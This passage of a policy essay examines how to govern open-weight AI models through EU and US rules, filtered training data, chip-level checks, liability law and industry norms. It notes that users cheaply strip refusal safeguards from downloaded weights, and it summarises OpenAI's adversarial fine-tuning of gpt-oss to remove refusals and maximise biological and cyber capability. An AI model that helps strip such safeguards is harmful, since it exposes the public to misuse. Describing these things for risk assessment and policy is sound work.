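| Revenue condition | None | Over $500 million a year for the fullest duties | Over $500 million a year |
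| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Exemption for open weights | Only below the systemic-risk level | None | None |
| Takes effect | August 2025 for these duties | January 2026 | January 2027 |

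The EU treats a model as general-purpose if it can produce text, images or video and was trained with at least about 10^23 operations. Developers of such models normally have to give regulators and business customers technical documentation, but the AI Act exempts them if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Exempt developers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, because openness does not make them less dangerous.

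By the estimate above, DeepSeek-V3 falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although the model that DeepSeek built on it in January 2025 came close to the best American ones. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first. Another gap, according to Gomes, is that someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the change is large. The Commission's guidelines set the cutoff at roughly a third of the computation used to train the original model, and the changes that matter most for safety need only a tiny fraction of that.

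Neither American law forbids releasing weights. A developer that publishes its framework and reports can put a dangerous model online as long as it is honest about what it has done. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The revenue condition also exempts well-funded start-ups from the fullest duties until their sales grow. The European Commission has stronger powers and can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't remove copies from private computers.

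In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a similarly limited export rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models but exempted weights that anyone could already download. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

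In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open ones.

### Safeguards trained into the weights

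A developer can also try to make the weights safer before releasing them. Most models learn late in training to refuse dangerous requests, but users can cheaply remove this safeguard from weights they have downloaded. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are harder to remove.

One method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon:

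1. A list of terms picked out documents that might contain such knowledge.
2. A small AI model read those documents and decided which to remove.
3. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text.
4. They compared these models with unfiltered ones, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

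The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt or a search tool supplied it. The experiment also used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a model of Kimi K3's size might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering works best for narrow subjects. A developer could hardly remove everything useful for cyberattacks without also removing much of what makes a model good at programming.

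Filters also make mistakes about which documents to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a method that tolerates these mistakes. They trained small models to store knowledge of a chosen subject in a separate set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. The models needed seven times as many training steps to relearn the subject as they did after an older removal method. Nobody has shown that this works in a leading model.

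In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to remove the safeguards and adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported that safeguards trained this way survived thousands of steps of further training. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that small changes in the tests could make such protection look much stronger than it was. Users also have unlimited time to try attacks that the developer didn't think to simulate.

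Filtering is the more promising of the two because it removes knowledge instead of hiding it. Neither method changes models that are already released, so people who want a language model without safeguards can keep using an earlier one, as many users of Stable Diffusion did.

### Checks built into chips

Gomes would put the controls in the chips that train and run models, since nobody can download a chip. He builds on a proposal called FlexHEG, in which each AI chip would have a second processor inside a tamper-proof case. That processor could confirm, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model or its data. He suggests three rules to begin with:

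1. The chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only on approved chips, and nobody can make unauthorised copies of them.
3. The chips report to an authority at regular intervals and slow down if they fail to do so.

The supply of chips is a strong chokepoint because Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. But if models could run only on approved chips, people could no longer freely download and run them, as they can with open-weight models now. For the most capable models, such a rule would therefore be closer to a restriction on release than to an alternative to one.

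Chips already in use would lack the checks. Gomes compares the transition with those for leaded petrol and CFCs, when governments set stricter standards for new products but let old ones remain for years. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the checks, chips without them would provide half of that power after one year and an eighth after three. The old chips would still work. That hardly matters when harm builds up from many products, as it did with lead and CFCs, but one old server might be enough for a single dangerous act. Home computers would also need the checks once they could run dangerous models.

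A government could also misuse the checks to watch lawful research or switch off a rival country's computers. Gomes would require independent audits, approval from several parties before any shutdown, and rules that expire unless governments renew them. These safeguards would take years to negotiate, and chip makers have little reason to add the checks before a law requires them.

### Whether restriction pushes use out of sight

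Gomes objects to restricting open weights mainly because people would turn to services in countries with weaker rules, smuggled hardware or unapproved tools, and regulators would then see less than before. As evidence he cites chip smuggling and a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

The smuggling and the survey show that people evade restrictions on AI, but not that evasion cancels the benefit of those restrictions. The smuggling followed controls on chips, not on weights, and the survey concerned public AI services that employers had banned. Even without restrictions, nobody can monitor what people do with a model they have downloaded. If a restriction on open weights moved some users to hosted services, the providers would see more of what those users do. Gomes himself accepts that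 limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

His second objection is that restriction would make poorer countries more dependent on a few foreign companies. He cites research that found public cloud services with AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Countries without such clusters can't train leading models, but they can download smaller ones and adapt them to local languages and needs.

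The American order of June 2026 strongly supports this objection. Customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of one government's decision, whereas nobody could have taken a downloaded model away from them. Two days after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on one from Alibaba.

Open weights can create dependence too. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese models gives China's government influence abroad. The House committees point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a country that already has a model's weights can keep using that version, so it depends on the developer mainly for later improvements.

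Many of the uses that Gomes wants to protect don't need the most capable models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model on their phones, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. A restriction on the few largest models wouldn't affect either. It would do more harm to universities, hospitals and small companies that want a leading model on their own servers because they can't send private data abroad.

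Tiered release is meant to preserve most of these benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show its risks are manageable. A developer might first offer hosted access, then give the weights to vetted institutions, and publish them once tests showed the risks were manageable or better defences had reduced them. Poorer countries would get the strongest models later, but could have supervised access in the meantime.

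The tiers work only if someone other than the developer decides when a model can move to the next one. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025, so one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. Even a binding standard would lose much of its value if developers in countries it didn't cover released equally capable models. The vetted institutions would also have to protect the weights. LLaMA's weights leaked even though Meta had shared them only with approved researchers.

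## Liability, from lead paint to model weights

A regulator that approves releases in stages has to judge each model's danger in advance. Liability leaves that judgement to the developer, which can release a model without permission but may have to pay for any harm that follows. The main forms of liability differ in what a victim has to prove:

- **Negligence:** the defendant caused the harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
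- **Strict liability:** the defendant caused the harm, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.
- **Product liability:** a defect in a product caused the harm. The maker often has to pay even if nobody can prove negligence.
- **Public nuisance:** the defendant unreasonably interfered with something the public shares, such as clean water or safe streets. Governments usually bring these claims and can demand money for a clean-up.

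### How the threat of a lawsuit restrains

Liability discourages harm by making whoever could cheaply prevent it pay for it. A factory that has to pay for the damage it causes will buy a $100 filter that prevents $1,000 of expected damage, even if no inspector requires it. Liability is most useful when makers know more about a danger than regulators do.

The threat of liability works only if victims can identify the defendant and prove that it caused the harm. The defendant must also have enough money to pay, and a court must be able to make it pay.

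*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates defendants who escape detection from defendants who can't pay, because earlier writers had often treated them as one problem. The difference affects the remedy. If victims can identify only one injurer in ten, a court could restore the incentive to take care by multiplying damages by ten, but that does nothing if the injurer already can't pay the original sum.

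### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed injurers who can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, since either would take everything.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. The developer could halve the risk for $100,000, which would reduce the expected harm by $500,000. But if the developer is worth only $10 million, it can lose no more than that. Its own expected loss is therefore $10,000, and it will not spend $100,000 to reduce it.

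Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. A careful firm pays nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely to have to pay. If courts regard the $100,000 precaution as reasonable care, the incentives are:

| Firm's assets | Expected loss without the precaution | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the firm spend $100,000? |
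|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | No |
| $150 million | $150,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $500,000 | $1 million | Yes |

Under a negligence rule, a careful firm doesn't pay for the harm its model still causes, so it may release the model even when the remaining expected harm of $500,000 is greater than the benefit.

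### Compulsory insurance

A government could require the $10 million firm to insure against the full $1 billion. A fair premium would be $1 million, or $500,000 if the firm took the precaution, so spending $100,000 on the precaution would now save the firm $500,000. If the firm expected to earn less than $600,000 from the model, the combined cost of the premium and the precaution, it would not release it.

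This depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same, and a fully insured firm then has no financial reason to take care. It may be less careful than an uninsured firm, which risks losing its own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that compulsory insurance can exclude people who can't afford the premium, even if their activity would do more good than harm. The best level of compulsory cover may therefore be lower than the full harm.

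An insurer could inspect a developer's tests and security before a release, but it could not observe what thousands of people later did with the weights. It would also have few past losses on which to base a premium. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

Legal costs can also use up a company's insurance cover. In February 2026 a Delaware court ordered an insurer to pay for the pesticide maker Syngenta's defence against injury claims, but under some of the policies those payments reduce the money left for damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Travelers Ordered to Pay for Syngenta’s Herbicide Defense Costs* (2026).

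### Lead paint

A handful of companies made the white lead pigment used in American house paint, and they were rich enough to pay damages. They also knew the pigment was dangerous. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017) recounts that in 1904 a doctor described children poisoned by dust from painted walls. In 1910 a lawyer for nearly all US paint manufacturers opposed a bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on products containing white lead, and the bill failed. In the 1930s the industry's trade association promoted lead paint for home interiors, although its members had discussed thousands of childhood poisonings a year.

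Causation was the main obstacle to lawsuits. An old wall may have many layers of paint, and a poisoned child's parents could rarely prove which company had made the lead pigment.

In 2000 Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers for creating a public nuisance, and nine other Californian cities and counties eventually joined. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing that it was toxic. They did not have to prove which company had made the paint on each wall. In 2014 the trial court ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a clean-up fund. The appeal court upheld most of the decision but found too little evidence that the companies' promotion had caused the use of lead paint in homes built after 1950.

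The local governments put the remaining bill at $670 million (San Francisco City Attorney, *CA Cities and Counties announce settlement agreement with NL Industries*, 2018). A year later they accepted $305 million from the three companies (San Francisco City Attorney, *California cities and counties announce groundbreaking $305 million settlement*, 2019), about a quarter of the original order.

The settlement came 41 years after the 1978 ban on lead paint in homes and 47 years after the last of the three companies stopped selling it. It paid for repairs but could not deter sales that had already ended. It is also a weak precedent. *Lead Paint As A Public Nuisance In California* (Zeman, 2017) reports that appeal courts in every other jurisdiction that had considered the issue had decided differently.

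### Paraquat and Roundup

The lawsuits over paraquat began while the weedkiller was still on sale, so they had a better chance of changing what companies sold. In more than 8,000 US cases, plaintiffs allege that Syngenta failed to warn users that paraquat could cause Parkinson's disease. Syngenta calls the evidence "fragmentary" and "inconclusive". Parkinson's has several possible causes, and many plaintiffs have to prove that they were exposed decades ago.

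Judge Nancy Rosenstengel dismissed the first paraquat test cases in April 2024 because she had rejected the expert evidence, as she recounts in a later order, *In re*. A year later the parties told her they had agreed on a global settlement. Its terms are secret, and individual plaintiffs can decline their offers. Some lawyers put the average payment at $100,000 or less before fees and medical debts, according to The New Lede's *Judge pressures Parkinson's patients over Syngenta paraquat settlement* (2026). At one law firm, 183 of the 217 clients with paraquat claims refused their offers.

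By July 2026 no paraquat case had gone to trial. Rosenstengel had ordered some of the nonsettling plaintiffs to testify about their exposure and illness. That month Faegre Drinker's *Paraquat MDL Lone Pine Order Creates New Hurdles for Nonsettling Plaintiffs* (2026) described a further order, a Lone Pine order, which typically requires plaintiffs to produce basic evidence early or risk dismissal. In late September hundreds of plaintiffs were still refusing to settle (Chandrasekhar, 2026, *Syngenta’s efforts to settle US herbicide litigation rejected by hundreds of plaintiffs*).

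Meanwhile, Syngenta had announced in March that it would stop making paraquat by the end of June. It cited competition from generic producers and said paraquat made up less than 1% of its sales, according to The New Lede's *Syngenta says it will stop making paraquat* (2026). It did not mention the lawsuits. *Syngenta exits paraquat production, but other manufacturers will continue supplying it* (2026), by the environmental campaign group EWG, suggests that the lawsuits were a motive. If so, liability can push a rich company out of a market while smaller generic producers, which have less to lose, keep supplying it.

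Roundup, a weedkiller based on glyphosate, is a clearer case of lawsuits changing what a company sells. Its owner, Bayer, denies that the weedkiller causes cancer, and US regulators have not required a cancer warning. But in 2021 Bayer announced that it would remove glyphosate from its US products for home gardeners, who had brought most of the claims. It said it was doing so "exclusively to manage litigation risk". The lawsuits led to a restriction that no regulator had ordered, though the dispute over cancer makes it hard to say how much harm this prevented.

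In June 2026 the US Supreme Court made such claims much harder to bring by ruling that states can't hold a company liable for omitting a cancer warning if federal regulators approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). In November a Missouri judge approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion for people with lymphoma (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*). Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000. The judge thought Bayer might have filed for bankruptcy if he had rejected the deal, so even a multinational company can approach the limit Shavell described.

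### The gun makers' shield

Legislatures can also remove liability. Starting in 1998, more than 30 American cities and counties sued gun makers, many arguing that the companies supplied dealers who sold to criminals. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, the largest US handgun maker, agreed with the federal government to fit safety locks and hold its dealers to a code of conduct. Gun owners boycotted the company, and its main competitors did not sign.

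In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes other people commit with their products. Victims can still sue over some defects, and they can sue if a dealer supplies someone obviously dangerous or a company knowingly violates sales or marketing laws.

The marketing exception led to a $73 million settlement in 2022 between the families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School and Remington, which had made the rifle used in the shooting. Remington was bankrupt, so its insurers paid. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against gun makers, finding that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they had aided illegal sales.

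Liability led to restrictions on Roundup and, briefly, on Smith & Wesson's guns. Both manufacturers were still selling the product and faced many claims at once. Lead paint was banned decades before its manufacturers paid to resolve liability claims. Paraquat is harder to classify, because dozens of countries banned it without waiting for American courts, and Syngenta gave a commercial reason for stopping.

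### The EU's new rules on software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends product liability to AI. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Under its recitals, reproduced by Lexaris, software is a product whether a customer downloads it or uses it online, and AI developers count as manufacturers.

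Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but businesses can't claim at all. If an AI system disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital could not use the directive to recover its costs, though an injured patient might have a claim.

Two changes help victims overcome obstacles that defeated many lead paint claims and could protect foreign AI developers. A court can presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue its importer or authorised representative.

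The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model is therefore safe from these claims. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so can asking for personal data in return, as IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes. Courts will have to decide whether the exclusion covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. They may also have to decide whether a model is "free and open-source" if its licence requires large firms to negotiate separate terms.

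A firm that builds an excluded model into a product it sells is liable for defects in that product, including those that came from the model. If a medical device gives a dangerous reading because of a free model inside it, the patient can sue the device maker but not the volunteer who published the model, so the device maker has good reason to test the model first. Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially also counts as its manufacturer.

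These rules fit accidents in commercial products much better than deliberate attacks. A model that follows a criminal's instructions is not obviously defective, and the criminal has not sold a product. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### American cases and bills

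The United States leaves most product liability to state law, and its courts are still deciding whether an AI system is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user. The family settled with the company and Google in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old filed a similar lawsuit against OpenAI, which denies responsibility for his death.

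Both cases concern hosted chatbots. If someone runs a downloaded model at home, the developer has no record of the conversation, and a victim may be unable to prove which model was involved.

Bills in Congress have taken opposite approaches to liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, proposed a federal right to sue AI developers over defective systems. Businesses that deploy AI would also be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. Foreign developers would have to name a U.S. agent to receive lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, proposed to protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work.

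Since January 2026, a California law has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that somebody else was responsible, and this is likely to be the main argument in cases involving open weights.

### Developer, modifier, host and user

Suppose that a developer publishes a model's weights. A stranger removes its safeguards and uploads the altered version to a model-sharing site, and a criminal downloads it and disables a hospital's computers. The hospital has four possible defendants:

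| Defendant | Can the hospital identify it? | Main difficulty in proving the claim | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usually, if investigators recover the model | Two other people acted after the release | Sometimes |
| Modifier | Often not, if the account is anonymous | The criminal might have used another version | Rarely |
| Host of the file | Yes | Legal protection for sites that store users' files | Often, for large sites |
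| User | Only if police trace the attack | Little, once police have found the person | Rarely |

The user is most clearly responsible, but a civil lawsuit is a weak threat to someone with few assets who expects to avoid detection. Prison is a stronger threat, and Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies for injurers who can't pay.

The developer is easier to find than the attacker. It would argue that it did not commit the crime and that the attacker could have used a different model. American courts often treat a stranger's crime as breaking the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. Researchers have shown repeatedly that users can remove safeguards cheaply, so the developer can't easily claim to have been surprised. If the developer ignored its own published safety framework, the hospital could use that as evidence of carelessness.

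Hosts have more protection. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from many claims over what their users post, and may well cover uploaded models. EU law generally protects hosts until they learn that a file is illegal. A company that runs the model for paying customers has a weaker defence, because it can watch for abuse and close accounts.

Gomes concludes that liability gives commercial companies an incentive to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. The hospital example supports this, although a commercial developer's decision can determine whether anyone gets the chance to misuse the model.

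### Weil's proposals for catastrophic risk

Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reveals a danger of catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened. He would also apply strict liability to advanced AI and require developers to carry insurance.

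For illustration, suppose that a release has a 1 in 100 chance of a small accident costing $10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion:

| | Small accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Ordinary damages | $10 million | Nobody can pay |
| Punitive damages added to the small accident | $1 million ÷ 1/100 = $100 million | None |

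The developer would owe $110 million after a small accident. Before the release, the expected cost of that liability is $1.1 million, which equals the expected harm from both risks.

The first difficulty is legal. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that condition. The Supreme Court has also said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, as they do in this example. Some states forbid insurance against punitive damages, so a small developer might be unable to pay them even with all the insurance it could buy.

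The calculation also needs a probability for an event that has never happened, and if a jury's estimate is ten times too high, the punitive damages will be too. A catastrophe may also come before any smaller accident has led to a lawsuit, for example if somebody uses a model to help make a pathogen. Weil's method would still improve incentives where small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes, such as poor testing.

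Strict liability raises a further problem for open weights, because much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose a release earns its developer $300,000, gives other people $5 million in benefits and causes an expected $1 million in harm. The public gains, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $700,000 and would keep the weights private.

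Liability would also affect some developers much more than others. Amazon and Google have assets in the United States that a court could seize, while a Chinese developer with no American property could ignore a judgment if it were willing to lose American customers. Having a legal agent in the United States would make the developer easier to sue but would not make it pay. Liability might therefore persuade only the American companies to stop publishing weights.

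## Substitutes and norms for open-weight AI models

If lawsuits persuaded only American companies to stop publishing weights, users could still download Chinese models. Fewer would do so if a substitute gave them most of what they wanted. Substitutes for CFCs worked because people wanted cold food and clean circuit boards rather than the gas itself. But many users of open-weight models want a copy that nobody else controls, and that lack of outside control is also what makes a dangerous model impossible to withdraw.

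### What users want from the weights

McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and another foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. According to The Innovator's *Why Companies Are Embracing Open Source AI*, 76% expected their organisations to use more open-source AI. The figure is only a rough guide to demand for open-weight models, because the question covered open-source AI in general. Drawing on the same survey, Dataconomy (2025) advised companies to choose open models for transparency, cost or deep customisation, and closed ones for speed, managed security or wide language coverage.

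Individual users give more detailed reasons. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. One member had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest hosting company would have charged $400. At that saving, a $2,000 graphics card would pay for itself after about 42 billion tokens, far more than a casual user needs. Another member calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to cover its cost.

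Privacy mattered to people with confidential data, such as a member who used a model in therapy. Others wanted to adapt models, often to stop them refusing horror stories or erotic role-play. Businesses and hobbyists adapt models on a large scale. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, many of them compressed or specialised versions, with about 200 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026.

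Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Many users want independence from the provider. Forum members complained that unannounced updates to hosted models had broken their work. The American order of June 2026 gave foreign customers a stronger reason to want this independence by taking Anthropic's two best models offline worldwide for 18 days, as the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes.

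### Which substitutes meet which wants

Suppose that governments restricted the release of only the most capable weights. Users would have five main substitutes, two of which are themselves open-weight models. The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Want | Hosted access | Vetted access for researchers | Weights trained on filtered data | Publicly funded computing | Older or smaller open models | What stays unmet |
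|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Mostly | No | Yes | For those who get a share | Yes, for simpler tasks | Cheap bulk work that needs a leading model |
| Privacy | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Leading ability on data that can't leave the building |
| Freedom to adapt | Within the provider's limits | Within agreed limits | Yes, outside the removed subject | Only with weights to adapt | Yes | Removing safeguards from the strongest models |
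| Research access | Little | Yes, if approved | Mostly | Partly | Yes, but not to the newest models | Unapproved researchers, and work on the removed subject |
| Independence | No | No | Yes, for that version | For countries that can pay | Yes, for that version | A leading model that no foreign government can switch off |

Hosted access would satisfy more people than the debate suggests. Customers who already use open-weight models through a hosting company never handle the weights, so a closed model at a similar price might suit them just as well. Open-weight models are free to download, but IT Brew reports that they can be expensive to set up because a business has to choose, host and evaluate them.

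Open-weight models trained on filtered data come closest to a drop-in replacement for unfiltered ones. A translator or a hospital would hardly notice that a model had never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But filtering suits only narrow subjects, so this substitute is available for biological threats but not for cyberattacks, the danger that worried governments most in 2026.

Publicly funded computing can help researchers train their own models instead of only adapting released weights. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organisation that only adapts other people's models can reach a "dead end" if the developer stops releasing them or changes the terms. To rebuild a model with different data, the organisation needs both the training recipe and the computing power. In 2025, Swiss public institutions trained an open model, Apertus, on a national supercomputer, and the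 US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to fully open models for science. Public projects on this scale are unlikely to match a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Older models cost nothing extra, since people already have them. But earlier research cited by Lee and colleagues found that users tend to move to a new model as soon as it beats the last one. Switching when every model is free shows that people prefer the newer model, but not that they need it. Most could probably manage with last year's model, with some inconvenience. Defenders against cyberattacks and organisations that need the most capable models for work on private data would have the strongest complaint.

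### Whether closed developers could play DuPont's part

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs when it expected to sell the replacements. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell hosted access, the main commercial substitute for open weights, so they could also profit from a restriction on open weights. That could make them useful allies for the restriction's supporters, or it could discredit the proposal.

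David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, takes the second view and has warned of regulatory capture by the largest AI companies (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and notes that Anthropic has released none, so it has nothing of its own to lose. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) makes a similar charge.

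Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the accusation in a statement published by the company in July 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies but would not stop criminals. When Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers, Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complained that critics will describe a bill as an attack on open source even if it burdens only closed developers.

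The companies' lobbying gives some support to both sides. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled, and proposed bans on Chinese models that created privacy and security risks. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which doesn't forbid anyone to release weights. In 2026 Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It also backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements, according to Axios.

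Compulsory testing would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, which makes it hard to dismiss as protectionism. But if regulators decided that a model was safe only when its developer could monitor users, even a neutral-sounding test would favour companies that sell hosted access. The measures on chips and distillation would mainly hold back Anthropic's rivals. They could still be justified, and Amodei's main stated reason for them is military competition with China rather than open weights.

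Other large companies profit from openness. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money can help predict its position. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions". OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) records that the letter had 235 signatories by early August, but that Anthropic was not among them. OpenAI has since written that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

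The CFC pattern therefore fits open-weight AI poorly. DuPont made both the harmful product and its replacement, so it could give up one and sell the other. In AI, the companies that would gain from a restriction are mostly not the ones that would have to stop releasing models, and some of the world's richest companies would lobby against it. A closed developer would also gain little from an American rule if customers could still download Chinese weights. Commercial interest on either side is weak evidence of whether the arguments are right. Even the open letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

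### From GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

Companies have sometimes withheld weights even though no law required it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two young researchers had already released their own copy of the full model in August, which cost about $50,000 in computing.

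OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They acted as a well-funded attacker would:

1. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks, and trained it to stop refusing.
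2. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for "high" danger.
3. They also compared it with other open-weight models.

The altered model did worse than o3 overall and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk.

If every developer reasons this way, small increases in dangerous capabilities can add up. For example, if each release is only 5% more capable than the last at some dangerous task, each one looks harmless by comparison, but capability at that task doubles after about 14 releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers regularly review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

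Many leading developers have also published safety frameworks setting out what they will test and when they will hold a model back. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and China's Zhipu (Z.ai), agreed to publish one. However, Özcan and colleagues found that Meta released its most advanced weights in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing such assessments.

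Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks for safety reasons. During that time it strengthened safeguards and let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", but this was only partly a surprise, because Axios also reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August under a more restrictive licence than before, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

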